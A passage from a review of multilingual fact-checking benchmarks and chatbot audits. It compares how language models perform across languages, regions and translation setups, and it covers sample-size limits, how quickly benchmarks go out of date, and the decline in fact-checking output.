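The paper describes translating the claims but doesn't say whether the articles were also in English. This could make a big difference, as Trieu, Nguyen-Tran and colleagues found in *ORBIT* (2026) when they varied the two languages separately. They took English claims, each with written evidence and an image, machine-translated the text into eight languages, and tested all 81 combinations of claim and evidence language. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen3-VL 4B, a small model that reads text and images, in the four low-resource languages. Random guessing among the three verdicts would score about 33%.

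| Language | Neither in English | Only the claim in English | Only the evidence in English | Both in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Javanese | 45.17% | 47.71% | 48.32% | 55.00% |
| Welsh | 42.51% | 43.24% | 46.40% | 55.00% |
| Māori | 35.38% | 38.70% | 42.79% | 55.00% |
| Tigrinya | 35.01% | 36.98% | 40.09% | 55.00% |

The language of the evidence mattered more than the language of the claim in all four languages, but only by about 1 to 4 points, although Trieu and colleagues call it the dominant cause of the drop. Switching only the claim to English recovered 1 to 3 points of a gap of 10 to 20, and most of the gain came only when both texts were in English. That gain is a best case for translating into English, because the English versions are the originals, and faulty translations into Māori or Tigrinya may have caused part of the drop.

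If Llama behaved similarly, translating only the claims could hardly have raised its Greek accuracy by 39 points. Either Shah also translated the articles, or much of the gain came from a change in how readily Llama answered "refuted". But there is far more training data for Greek than for Tigrinya, so the comparison is only rough.

### Two earlier studies that disagree

In *The Perils & Promises of Fact-checking with Large Language Models* (2023), Quelle and Bovet had already tried translating claims before checking them. GPT-3.5 judged up to 500 claims per language, once in the original and once in Google's English translation.

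Without search, translation raised the F1 score in 12 of 13 languages, all except Thai. The largest gain was in Telugu, from 27 to 67 out of 100. Accuracy improved in only 10 languages, and in French it fell from 82% to 75%. When GPT-3.5 could search Google, with fact-checking sites filtered out, translation still raised F1 in 10 languages, but the gain in Telugu was only 7 points (70 to 77). Search results apparently made up for much of what GPT-3.5 had failed to recall when given the claim in Telugu.

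Singhal, Shao and colleagues (2024), in *A Comparative Study of Translation Bias and Accuracy*, got quite different results with newer models. They tested 15 languages of X-FACT, grouped into five language families with 600 claims each, and supplied no evidence. The models judged each claim directly, after translating it themselves in a separate session, or after Google had translated it. These are the results for GPT-4o:

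| Claims | Direct | Translated by GPT-4o | Translated by Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romance | 30.8% | 29.0% | 25.0% |
| Slavic | 33.2% | 32.5% | 26.8% |
| Turkic | 26.5% | 25.0% | 23.5% |
| Indo-Aryan | 25.0% | 30.0% | 26.2% |
| Georgian | 4.7% | 21.8% | 21.2% |

Translation helped with Indo-Aryan and Georgian claims but not with the rest. GPT-4o did better with its own translations than with Google's in every language family. Singhal and colleagues think this is because a model's translation suits its own way of processing language. The quality of the translations may matter too. By an automatic measure, GPT-4o's were clearly better than Google's for Romance and Slavic languages. Google's were better for Turkic languages, but GPT-4o still scored slightly higher with its own. Llama 3.1 405B, however, did better with Google's translations in the Slavic and Indo-Aryan groups.

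The large Georgian gain probably has little to do with fact-checking. The Georgian claims are spread evenly over five labels, so guessing would score 20%. GPT-4o scored 4.7%, and Llama 3.1 405B got none of the 600 claims right. Ignorance alone can't explain scores this far below chance, so the models more likely gave answers the scoring program couldn't match to a label. Shcharbakova and colleagues saw something similar on X-FACT, where Mistral Nemo answered 161 Georgian claims in a language that was neither Georgian nor English. Translation may have fixed the format of the answers without making the verdicts any better than guesses.

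The two studies use different claims, labels, translations and models, so it is hard to say why they disagree. One plausible reason is that GPT-4o reads Spanish or Polish much better than GPT-3.5 did, and so gains less from English.

### What a gain from translation shows

A model without search that gets a claim wrong in Telugu but right in English doesn't necessarily lack the knowledge. As with Poly-FEVER's parallel claims, it probably had the facts and failed to use them in Telugu, unless it guessed or leaned more towards "false" in English. With gold evidence, as in Shah's test, the article supplies the facts, so we can infer even less from a gain about what the model knows.

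Average scores also don't show how translation affects individual claims. Out of 100 claims, a model might get 20 right only in English and 10 right only in the original language. Translating the claims into English would raise its accuracy by 10 percentage points, even though it would now get 10 claims wrong that it got right in the original language.

*INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, 2026) uses multiple-choice exam questions in 91 languages, each with an English translation. It sorts answers into four groups: right in both languages, right only in English, right only in the original language, and wrong in both. An answer that is right in only one language suggests that the model has the knowledge but fails to use it in the other language, while one that is wrong in both may mean that the model lacks the knowledge. The same method would work for claims that fact-checkers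 have reviewed.

The results also suggest that translation is no longer a good default for the strongest models. GPT-5.5 fell from 77.5% in the original languages to 71.3% in English, Claude Opus 4.7 from 74.5% to 70.2%, and Gemini 3.5 Flash from 79.7% to 71.2%. But Llama 3.1 8B, one of the two models in Shah's experiment, rose from 34.7% to 47.0%.

For Gemini and GPT-5.5, the fall was largest on knowledge found mainly in local sources, such as regional dishes and folk practices, where a translator can easily lose the one name the model would have recognised. Claude's fall was largest on questions whose answer depends on the country. When a question about the voting age is in Greek, the language hints at the country, and translating the question into English can remove that hint. A translated claim about "the prime minister" could lose the same information.

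Shah found gains from translation with two small models released in 2024, tested on 190 claims in each of two European languages. These results are a reason to try translation with a small model that a newsroom runs on its own computers, but a newsroom using a current frontier model could well get worse results by translating first.

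## Languages, regions and tasks the benchmarks leave out

The seven main benchmarks and studies each cover from 5 to 54 languages. The table shows how much of each is in English, where the claims come from, and whether they include images or videos.

| Benchmark | Languages | Share of English | Source of claims | Text or media |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-FACT | 25 | None | Fact-checkers' websites | Text |
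| Poly-FEVER | 11 | 9% | Mostly altered Wikipedia sentences | Text |
| FactSpan | 30 | 38% | X-FACT and newer ClaimReview records | Text |
| Qazi et al. | 47 | 35% | Fact-checkers' ClaimReview records | Text |
| VeriTaS | 54 | 39% | Fact-checkers' articles | Text, images, videos |
| CommunityFact | 5 | Nearly half | Community Notes on X | Text |
| EuroVerdict | 8 | About 12% | Fact-checks, picked by hand | Text |

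The number of languages in a benchmark is a poor guide to its coverage. VeriTaS has the most languages, but Rothermel and colleagues count only 37 with at least 50 claims, and English, Spanish and Hindi together make up 56% of the benchmark.

### How a language drops out

Most of these benchmarks can include a language only if professional fact-checkers publish in it, which they do in about 70 languages, and software can process their articles. A benchmark can therefore cover a region's stories well but omit its languages. *M4FC*, a benchmark of claims about images, draws on 22 fact-checking organisations, including one each in Kenya, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Nigeria and South Sudan. These four supply 19% of the articles but publish in English or French, and none of the benchmark's African rumours are in Swahili or Hausa.

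Minimum size requirements exclude more languages. *M4FC* keeps claims in their original language only if that language has at least 40 claims, and otherwise uses English translations. Its Danish, Japanese, Greek and Chinese fact-checkers contributed fewer than 30 articles each, so their claims appear only in English. *FactSpan* required 100 claims per language, and *MultiCW*, a dataset for spotting claims worth checking, started with a threshold of 1,500 examples. Such limits are reasonable because a score based on a handful of claims is unreliable, but they exclude the languages that researchers already know least about.

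Other filters exclude certain types of claims. FactSpan leaves out more than 5,000 claims that depended on a picture, video or recording. Yet according to an estimate cited in *M4FC*, about 80% of the online misinformation that fact-checkers have checked since 2020 combines text with such media. VeriTaS includes images and videos but leaves out videos longer than five minutes. Rothermel and colleagues say their pipeline may have to handle audio-only content in future.

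A benchmark can also lack true claims in a particular language. In the original data of *M4FC*, most of the true claims are in English or Portuguese and all the Arabic claims are false, because many fact-checkers never publish articles about true claims. A model could label every Arabic claim correctly just by recognising the script. *M4FC* therefore uses true claims written by GPT-4o in its multilingual test.

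### How many claims a comparison needs

VeriTaS adds 1,000 claims per quarter, of which 58 would be in Hindi if the language's share were the same as in the whole benchmark (5.8%). An accuracy of 80% measured on 58 claims has a 95% margin of error of about 10 percentage points, using the approximation 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the accuracy and n is the number of claims. The table gives the margins at 80% accuracy for other languages.

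| Language | Claims in one quarter | Margin | Claims in all 25 quarters | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 390 | ±4 | 9,750 | ±0.8 |
| Spanish | 109 | ±8 | 2,725 | ±1.5 |
| Hindi | 58 | ±10 | 1,450 | ±2 |
| A language with 50 claims in total | 2 | – | 50 | ±11 |

The newest quarter alone is too small for comparing most languages. Within one quarter, a gap between English and Hindi has to exceed about 11 points to be unlikely to be due to chance. Pooling five quarters would reduce this to about 5 points, but the oldest claims would be more than a year old, and a recent model may have seen them in training.

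Rothermel and colleagues therefore split their results for that quarter only into English and non-English. With search, the mean squared error of Claude Opus 4.6 was 0.172 in English and 0.188 in the other languages. The gap was larger for GPT-5.2 (0.261 and 0.393) and Qwen 3.5 (0.237 and 0.354). GPT-4o did better outside English. Readers can infer little about any single language from these averages. If a model completely reversed both verdicts in a language with two claims, its non-English error would rise by only about 0.013.

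A larger sample would help with languages such as Hindi. Rothermel and colleagues suggest expanding from 25,000 claims towards the roughly 400,000 available fact-checks, and each quarter currently costs them only about $660 in fees, plus computing time. But more money would not enlarge the sample for a language whose fact-checkers publish only a few articles per quarter.

Parallel claims make better use of a small sample because they remove chance differences in difficulty between two sets of claims. Measuring a 5-point accuracy gap to within 5 points takes about 490 claims per language if the sets are separate. If the same claims appear in both languages and the model gets 15% of them right in only one language, about 230 are enough.

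### English claims from six regions

A model may struggle to check a claim about Kenya even when the claim is in perfect English. Mirza, Coelho and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Global-Liar* with 600 English statements, 100 from each of six regions. They took the false half from AFP's fact-checks and the true half from leading newspapers in each region, and translated some of the Latin American statements from Spanish or Portuguese.

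Researchers tested versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023. On the 300 statements from before the models' knowledge cutoff, the March version of GPT-4 was right about 96% of the North American ones and 64% of the African ones. With 50 statements per region, the margin of error on this 32-point gap is about 14 points, so the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. The June version did worse in both regions, at 88% and 48%. It answered "unclear" for 42 true statements, compared with 9 for the March version, and the researchers counted that answer as wrong.

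In *Understanding Inequality of LLM Fact-Checking over Geographic Regions*, Coelho, Mirza and colleagues (2025) repeated the test with three models from 2024 and a slightly revised set of statements, all from before the models' cutoffs. The models received the statement alone, the statement with access to Wikipedia, or the statement with the article it came from. Each cell of the table gives accuracy for the Global North (North America, Europe and Asia-Pacific) first, then for the Global South (Africa, Latin America and the Middle East).

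| Model | Statement only | With Wikipedia | With the article |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 74.7% / 55.3% | 42.3% / 23.3% | 99.7% / 97.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 92.0% / 77.7% | 63.0% / 34.0% | 99.0% / 98.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89.0% / 75.3% | 88.3% / 72.0% | 99.7% / 98.3% |

The paper's summary figure, 29.5% higher accuracy for the Global North, is an average of relative differences. The average gap across the nine tests is about 13 percentage points.

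Africa accounts for much of the gap between North and South. Given only the statement, Llama scored 67% for Africa, 76% for the Middle East, 83% for Latin America and 84% for Asia-Pacific. In the earlier study, the March version of GPT-4 did better on Latin America than on Asia-Pacific. "North" and "South" are therefore rather crude categories for this purpose.

Two of the models appear to do much worse with Wikipedia, and Coelho and colleagues describe their accuracy as below random guessing. Most of that drop comes from the models answering "unclear", which someone guessing at random would never do. Claude gave a definite verdict on 551 of the 600 statements without Wikipedia and 315 with it, and about 92% of those verdicts were right in both cases. The paper doesn't break the abstentions down by region, but the pattern resembles what Qazi and colleagues found, where models answered far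 less often about the Global South.

Wikipedia is also a poor place to check many rumours. One false statement concerned quotations in which Vladimir Putin supposedly criticised the lifestyle of rich Africans. GPT-4o looked up the article on Putin, requested two sections that didn't exist, retrieved a passage about his public image, and answered "false". The verdict was right, but the excerpt in the paper contains nothing about the quotations.

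When the models were given the article, the regional gap shrank to 2 points or less. This suggests that they mainly lacked facts about Africa and had no special difficulty reading about it. However, the test was very easy, because the article supplied with each false statement was AFP's own fact-check.

### Indian claims in English and Telugu

*Automatic Fact-checking in English and Telugu* (Chikkala, Vykopal and colleagues, 2025) kept the subject matter the same and changed the language. X-FACT has no Telugu, and existing Telugu collections were small or unavailable. The team compiled 5,006 English claims about India, 2,568 true and 2,438 false, and translated them into Telugu with Google Translate. Three native speakers then made 31,465 corrections, about six per entry. Poly-FEVER also relied on Google for translation but had no such correction stage.

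The table gives F1 scores out of 100 for three of the five models. In the second condition, the models also received relevant passages from web pages that annotators had collected for each claim. These passages were in English even when the claim was in Telugu.

| Model | Claim only, English | Claim only, Telugu | With passages, English | With passages, Telugu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.2 | 43.0 | 86.1 | 80.5 |
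| Llama 3.3 70B | 75.1 | 70.7 | 77.2 | 80.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 64.7 | 57.4 | 83.2 | 78.1 |

Neither the region nor the choice of claims can explain Llama 3's 37-point gap, because the claims are the same. Its Telugu score is below the roughly 50 expected from guessing, so it may have strongly favoured one answer. Llama 3.3, a newer model of the same size, had a gap of only 4 points, which shows that a language gap can be mostly specific to one model version.

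English passages nearly closed Llama 3's gap, though some of the pages were fact-checks and could have contained the verdict. Llama 3 did much worse when another model retrieved the documents, scoring 58.2 in English and 40.8 in Telugu, lower than with no documents.

In one error, a model misread an English abbreviation kept in the Telugu text of a claim. The claim was that India's defence minister had opened 44 bridges built by the BRO, a government agency that builds border roads. The model took "BRO" to mean "brother" and objected that the minister himself, not his brother, had opened the bridges.

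Chikkala and colleagues acknowledge that translated claims don't fully represent what Telugu speakers write. Their dataset counts partly true claims as false, as FactSpan does.

*Fair Fact-Checking* (2026) found a language gap across more languages, testing eight models with 3 to 70 billion parameters on the same 1,500 claims in eight languages. It measured AUROC, the probability that a model rates a random true claim as more credible than a random false one (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). A general tendency to answer "false" doesn't affect AUROC, but it made the Poly-FEVER results hard to interpret. English scored higher by 0.046 on average, and by 0.116 and 0.130 for the two smallest models.

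### The work before the verdict

In nearly all of these benchmarks, the model receives a finished claim and gives a verdict. Before reaching a verdict, a fact-checker has to notice the claim, work out what a post is asserting, look for earlier fact-checks and find evidence. Each of these steps can differ between languages.

*M4FC* covers several tasks that other benchmarks leave out, using 4,982 images and 6,980 claims in ten languages. Its tasks include extracting a claim from a screenshot, detecting fake images, finding an image's original context, and comparing a photo with a satellite view of its supposed location. Gemini 1.5 Flash extracted the claim accurately from 38 of the 50 posts that the researchers examined. In one failure, it missed a post's sarcasm and produced the opposite claim.

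Mistakes in extracting the claim or finding the image's context can lower the final score considerably. Given the correct claim and no evidence, GPT-4o mini reached an F1 of 71.9 on English claims, but it reached only 61.7 when it extracted the claim itself. Its score rose to 88.9 when it was also given the image's true context, such as when and where the photo was taken, but only to 73.7 when it had to find the context itself. Finding the context was the hard part, and a benchmark that supplies it would not test this.

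The results by language in *M4FC* are less informative. GPT-4o mini did worst in Turkish, but the Turkish fact-checker supplied only 52 articles. If 30% of them are in the test set, as in the benchmark as a whole, the Turkish score is based on about 16 claims and has a margin of error of around 20 points.

#### Spotting claims worth checking

*MultiCW* tests whether a model can tell claims worth checking from trivial statements, opinions and common knowledge. It has 123,722 examples in 16 languages, balanced between formal texts and informal posts. Small trained models were 96% to 98% accurate in Portuguese, French and German but only 80% to 81% in Arabic. General models also struggled with Arabic, and with Bulgarian.

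The builders attribute such gaps to differences in how languages express claims, but the origin of the examples may be a better explanation. For Arabic, Bulgarian, English, Spanish and Turkish, the source datasets included real informal posts that were not worth checking. They had none for the other 11 languages, including Portuguese, French and German, so the builders translated English ones. A trained model may have learned to recognise translated text, which would make those 11 languages look easier. Comparing the English, Spanish and Turkish scores with the rest would be a simple check.

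#### Finding an earlier fact-check

A rumour that reaches Bangladesh may already have a fact-check in English. Pikuliak, Srba and colleagues built the MultiClaim dataset to test whether software can find such fact-checks (*Multilingual Previously Fact-Checked Claim Retrieval*, 2023). It contains 205,751 fact-checks in 39 languages and 28,092 social media posts in 27 languages, with 31,305 links between them made by fact-checkers. In 4,212 of these pairs, the post and the fact-check are in different languages.

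The best method translated everything into English and then compared the texts by meaning. It placed the right fact-check among its top ten results for 83% of posts in the same language as the fact-check and 56% of posts in a different language. Without translation, the best results were 70% and 22%. The same-language scores are higher partly because those searches covered only fact-checks in that language, while the others covered the whole collection. For the same reason, languages with few fact-checks look easier than languages with many.

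Translation can remove useful information. For example, one Bengali post said that educational institutions would reopen on 18 January. The original language suggests that the post is about Bangladesh, but the English translation could be about any country. In all of MultiClaim's larger groups of cross-language pairs, the fact-check is in English, so it provides little evidence of whether a system would match a Bengali post with a Hindi fact-check.

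Language models can do the last part of the search by judging whether a fact-check fits a post. In *Large Language Models for Multilingual Previously Fact-Checked Claim Detection* (2025), Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues tested seven models in 20 languages. Scores were about 4.5% lower on average when the post and the fact-check were in different languages. The models did worse in low-resource languages, where translation into English helped.

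All the instructions in that study were in English. In *Investigating Language and Retrieval Bias in Multilingual Previously Fact-Checked Claim Detection*, Vykopal, Karamolegkou and colleagues (2026) translated the instructions into the other languages and gave six open models the same 16,000 pairs of posts and fact-checks. This isolates the effect of the instruction language, which the Poly-FEVER tests could not do. For same-language pairs, when the prompt contained only a question, translating it lowered macro-F1 by 4 points on average, and by 9 for Qwen3 14B. When the prompt also described the task, translation raised the average by 2 points. Describing the task seems to remove most of the disadvantage of non-English instructions.

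Vykopal and colleagues also found that search systems return some fact-checks far too often. COVID-19 and vaccines were the subject of 23% of the posts but 49.5% of the retrieved fact-checks. This isn't necessarily a fault in the search method, because the collection may contain many fact-checks about the pandemic. Other cases are clearly faults. One system ranked a stray piece of website code first more often than any other entry.

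#### Measuring inequality between languages

*Performance unfairness of large language models in cross-language fact-checking* (2026), a study from Hong Kong Baptist University, used 4,500 claims in nine languages to test whether models follow instructions, classify claims correctly, produce evidence and judge how much a claim needs checking. Models performed better in languages with more resources. Assigning the model a restricted role in the prompt reduced the differences between languages, and fine-tuning reduced them more, especially for judging which claims need checking.

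The study measures inequality with statistics such as the Gini coefficient, which economists use for incomes and which is 0 when all languages have the same score. These statistics should be reported with the average score, because they can improve when a model gets worse. If a model scores 90 in English and 60 in Bengali, the coefficient is 0.1. Fine-tuning that lowered the English score to 60 would reduce the coefficient to 0 without improving the Bengali score.

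## How quickly the results go out of date

Shah's experiments with damaged evidence appeared in November 2026, but they tested two models from 2024, Llama 3.1 8B (July) and Qwen 2.5 7B (September). Their scores are little help to anyone choosing among current models. Results can also go out of date because claims end up in the training data of later models, the facts behind a claim change, or scores rise so close to the maximum that the benchmark no longer separates good models from better ones.

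### Which benchmarks age in which way

Any benchmark that stays fixed after release will eventually overlap with training data. This applies to X-FACT, Poly-FEVER, FactSpan, EuroVerdict and the dataset of Qazi et al. How soon the overlap starts depends on how long developers take to release a model after its knowledge cutoff. He et al. list a cutoff of August 2025 for GPT-5.2, which came out a little over three months later in December, and January 2025 for Gemini 3 Pro, which came out about ten months later in November. A claim made today could therefore be in a new model's training data within the next two quarters, so the quarterly updates of VeriTaS are only just frequent enough.

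Changing facts are a different problem because they can make the label itself wrong. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), an ISD test of six chatbots on US voting rules, covered one rule that had changed. Arizona voters whose ballot signature couldn't be verified used to have five business days after a federal election to fix the problem. A temporary law made it five calendar days for elections from 2024 to 2026. Five of the six chatbots gave the old deadline in at least one of the two test languages. A benchmark that still labelled the old deadline "true" would penalise the one chatbot that was up to date.

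X-FACT and FactSpan contain claims about budgets and other figures that change from year to year, so the correct verdict can depend on the date. Giving the model the date of the claim, as Singh and colleagues did for CommunityFact, largely solves this problem. The lay prompts of Qazi and colleagues gave no date, so a model might have had to guess which year the claim was about. Poly-FEVER is less affected because facts such as whether an actress has been in a film rarely change.

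If a test that lets models search the web is repeated a year later, the available evidence will have changed even if the facts haven't, because some pages will have been added and others removed. Rothermel and colleagues could not open about 8,800 (4.2%) of the fact-checking articles they tried to download. They exclude pages published after the claim so that new material can't help a model, but this doesn't solve the problem of deleted pages.

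Some tests leave more room for improvement than others. In the tests by Coelho and colleagues, models that received the source article were right at least 97% of the time, which leaves almost no room. CommunityFact may also be close to its limit, since about one label in ten is debatable and the best macro-F1 is already 85.8. VeriTaS has more room. Its labels differ from human scores by a mean squared error of 0.034, while the best model's error on the newest quarter was 0.183. The gap is smaller when models are scored only on whether they correctly classify a claim as acceptable, unacceptable or undecided. Gemini 3 Flash with search was right on 90.5% of claims, and the benchmark's own labels agree with people on 97.5%.

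### How old the models and claims are

The table gives the newest model in each study. By December 2026 the strongest public models were Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4, and none of these studies includes any of them.

| Study | Latest claims | Newest model tested | Model released | Study published | Model's age at publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-FACT | 2021 at the latest | mBERT | November 2018 | June 2021 | 31 months |
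| Poly-FEVER | Mostly 2017 | LLaMA-3.1 8B | July 2024 | March 2025 | 8 months |
| FactSpan | February 2025 | Llama 3.3 70B | December 2024 | June 2025 | 6 months |
| EuroVerdict | December 2023 or later | Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | July 2025 | 12 months |
| Qazi et al. | June 2023 (main sample) | o1-preview | September 2024 | September 2025 | 12 months |
| VeriTaS | March 2026 | Gemma 4 31B | April 2026 | July 2026 | 3 months |
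| CommunityFact | December 2025 | Grok-4.3 | Spring 2026 | 2026 | Under 9 months |
| Shah | Same as EuroVerdict | Qwen 2.5 7B | September 2024 | November 2026 | 26 months |

Qazi and colleagues published 27 months after the last claim in their main sample. Part of that delay went into careful work, since two people coded each of the 120,000 replies to the lay prompts. VeriTaS is much faster, mainly because language models do the labelling. Even so, its newest model was eight months old by December 2026, and o1-preview was 27 months old.

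A study can also test mostly modest models on recent claims. Singh and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to write and label the claims in CommunityFact, but the only OpenAI model they tested was the much smaller GPT-5-nano.

### Findings that outlive a model

A score applies to one version of a model, and the next version can perform very differently. For example, the Telugu gap shrank between Llama 3 and Llama 3.3.

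Tools built around models age as well. DEFAME, the system that plans its own searches before giving a verdict, came out in 2025. On the newest VeriTaS quarter, it did worse with every model than the same model did with a plain search tool:

| Model | MSE with plain search | MSE inside DEFAME |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.183 | 0.282 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.275 | 0.450 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.360 | 0.465 |

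A second system, Loki, had errors between 1.1 and 1.6 with the same three models, which is worse than always answering "not enough information". Each result comes from a single run, and the errors may come from poor handling of videos rather than poor reasoning. But a newsroom that chose either system because of earlier results would have good reason to test it again.

Design flaws remain even as models improve. Abstention-friendly accuracy will still give a perfect score to a model that never answers, and FactSpan will still count half-truths as false.

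Other findings need to be retested in newer models to see whether they still hold. The weakness in Hindi may be one that lasts. Qazi and colleagues found that models mostly from 2023 and 2024 gave far fewer definite verdicts in Hindi than in English. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six newer chatbots in February 2026 with multiple-choice questions about same-day BBC news. All six did worst in Hindi, with an average accuracy of 79%, compared with 89% to 91% in English, Arabic, French, Russian and Turkish.

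The cause may have changed since the earlier study. The newer chatbots searched the web, which the earlier models did not. For Hindi questions, however, they cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet, and the English pages often lacked the details needed to answer. One question, for example, was about when and where a Lamborghini crashed in Kanpur, India. The Hindi questions may also have been harder to answer from the web, because each language had its own set.

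### What upkeep costs

VeriTaS costs $660 per quarter in fees to model providers, or 66 cents per claim, and has cost about $16,500 so far. Rothermel and colleagues also run Llama 4 Maverick, one of the four labelling models, on their own hardware, which takes about 116 GPU hours per quarter. They have promised updates until the end of 2028, which will require 11 more quarters after March 2026 and about $7,300 in fees at the current rate.

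A research group can easily afford this, but the figure excludes staff time, which is probably the larger expense. Staff have to replace models that developers withdraw, repair the downloading tools when a platform changes its pages, and occasionally check that the labels still match human judgement.

XFACTA is a benchmark of about 2,400 social media claims, many with images. Its builders announced that they would update it continuously, but He and colleagues report that the last update came in August 2025 and consider the project no longer maintained. FactSpan was still at its first version eight months after release. VeriTaS has a schedule and an end date for its promised updates, so other researchers at least know what to expect.

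Two collections, ClaimsKG and CimpleKG, add new fact-checks every day, and a researcher could draw a fresh test from either. But both are limited to text, and because neither is designed as a benchmark, the researcher would still have to clean up the claims and choose a balanced sample.

### Fewer fact-checks to draw on

Benchmark updates depend on fact-checkers continuing to publish. Rothermel and colleagues found that the number of ClaimReview records grew until the first quarter of 2025 and has fallen since. That year, Google stopped highlighting ClaimReview results in its search pages, which removed one reason for newsrooms to add the code. The latest VeriTaS release still drew on the Data Commons feed, but Rothermel and colleagues list the possible closure of the feed and of Google's ClaimReview services as risks to future updates.

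Fact-checkers have also lost income. In early 2025, Meta stopped paying fact-checkers in the United States to rate posts on its platforms. PolitiFact (2026) names the decision as a likely contributor to recent closures. Meta's programme continues in other countries, but its average share of fact-checkers' revenue fell from 45.5% in 2024 to 34.3% in 2025, according to a survey by the International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN), *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026). Grants are now the largest source of revenue, and 76% of the organisations surveyed described their finances as vulnerable or in crisis.

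Fact-checking has declined only modestly so far. *2025 census* (Ryan, 2025) reported that the volume of fact-checking articles was down by about 6%. The number of active projects has dropped by a similar proportion, from a peak of 464 in 2024 to 437 in June 2026. The trend is more worrying than the total. Ryan found that only 10 projects opened in 2025, while more than 30 stopped posting.

A 6% decline hardly matters for a benchmark's English claims, but it could matter a great deal for smaller languages, since 19 of X-FACT's 25 languages each depend on a single website. If the newsroom behind one of those websites closes, its language may disappear from every later release. A benchmark's total would not reveal the loss if it stayed at 1,000 claims per quarter.

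### Testing live chatbots

An audit of live chatbots avoids much of the delay. Researchers ask current chatbots about claims that are spreading now, or rules that apply now, and publish a few weeks or months later. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, published one such audit in August 2026. The American broadcaster NPR carried out another, *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), with NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. The table compares these two audits with the ISD election test and the BBC news test.

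| Audit | Answers collected | Published | Questions | Models | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Fact | Five months from February 2026 | August 2026 | Total not given | 5 | English |
| NPR | Mid-July 2026 | August 2026 | 30 | 6 | English |
| De la Fuente and colleagues | Mid-June 2026 | September 2026 | 200 per language | 6 | English, Spanish |
| Suzgun and colleagues | 9–22 February 2026 | May 2026 | 2,100 | 6 | Six |

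#### Before and after a fact-check

Full Fact's reporters wrote a neutral question about each claim they were checking and put it to three Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT just before publishing their article, and again afterwards. This measures how much a new fact-check helps, which a fixed benchmark can't do. Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted a fake picture of a broken window on a Ryanair plane, but all three corrected themselves once the fact-check was online. Grok also withdrew a false quotation from Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then claimed that Mamdani was not the mayor.

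Full Fact counted 39 major errors, 33 before publication and 6 after. Many of these entries cover several models, and readers can't calculate an error rate without knowing how many questions were asked. Google objected that the Gemini models were out of date and that Full Fact had reached them through a developer channel. Two of the three Gemini models, 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro, were from an older generation. Google also said that the Gemini website consistently debunked the same claims in a retest. But by then Gemini could find Full Fact's articles, so the retest was easier than the original test.

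#### State propaganda in English

NPR and NewsGuard tested six chatbots on 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. For each story, they asked a neutral question, such as whether an event had happened, and a leading one that assumed it had. To count as a debunk, an answer had to reject the story at the start, analyse it accurately and reach the right conclusion. The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. The stories went unchallenged more often on the first page of ordinary search results than in the chatbots' answers.

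With 30 questions per chatbot, a score of 75% has a margin of error of at least 15 points, so the audit is better suited to judging chatbots as a group than to ranking them. It also lists products such as ChatGPT and Claude without their model versions, which makes it hard to tell later which versions the researchers tested.

#### Voting rules in English and Spanish

The ISD test is the most useful of the three summer audits for comparing the two languages, because de la Fuente and colleagues asked the same questions in both. For each of ten US states, they wrote 15 ordinary questions about voting and 5 leading questions based on false or misleading claims. Six chatbots answered every question once in each language, giving 2,400 answers.

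On the ordinary questions, 71% of the English answers were accurate and complete, compared with 55% of the Spanish ones. With 900 answers per language, the margin of error on this 16-point gap is about 4 points. GPT-5.5 had the smallest gap, with 89% in English and 82% in Spanish, a difference that could be due to chance. Meta's Muse Spark scored 61% in English and 38% in Spanish. Most of the overall decline came from Spanish answers that were correct but left out something a voter needed, such as a deadline.

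One likely cause of the language gap is that the chatbots sometimes answered without searching. Only a third of the answers without citations were complete, and fewer than one in ten of those in Spanish were. If missed searches are a cause, a developer could narrow the gap by making the chatbot search more often, without improving the model's Spanish.

The gap nearly vanished on the leading questions, where the chatbots refuted the false or misleading claim in 91% of English answers and 89% of Spanish ones. These questions are much closer to claim verification than the ordinary ones, so the 16-point gap shouldn't be read as a gap in fact-checking ability. But the claims were American controversies that the media had covered extensively, and de la Fuente and colleagues warn that the result may not hold for new or local rumours. A language model also graded these answers, and people checked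 only 5% of them.

Earlier audits had found larger differences on false claims. Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues (2025), in *AI Misinformation Monitor*, tested ten chatbots in seven languages for NewsGuard and found higher failure rates in Russian, Chinese and Spanish than in English. The rates in Russian and Chinese were above 50%, counting refusals to answer as failures. The Spanish disadvantage on voting information dates back to at least 2024, when two news organisations found errors in more than half of the Spanish answers and 43% of the English ones (Fortune, 2024). The scoring differed too much between studies to show whether the gap between Spanish and English has narrowed, but the gap has persisted beyond the models of 2024.

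#### What speed costs

These audits focus much more on whether chatbots reject falsehoods than on whether they accept true claims. A chatbot that rejected every claim would get full marks on NPR's questions and on ISD's leading ones. Full Fact's list suggests that wrongly rejecting something true is a real risk, since Gemini 3.1 Pro dismissed genuine footage of a 2020 market fire as AI-generated.

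Models can sometimes answer questions about recent events without recent information. When Suzgun and colleagues turned off web search, the chatbots still answered 51% to 61% of the questions about that day's news correctly, compared with 20% for random guessing among the five options. With search on, accuracy fell by an average of 16 to 17 points when the answer options were removed, so the multiple-choice scores overstate how well the chatbots answer open-ended questions.

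Repeated audits are hard to compare when the claims change. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) tests 11 chatbots on ten false claims at a time. In January 2026, NewsGuard found that they repeated false claims more than 28% of the time. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology*, NewsGuard chooses claims in the month they are spreading, so the claims change from one audit to the next. With only ten claims, a harder set could raise the failure rate even if the chatbots had improved.

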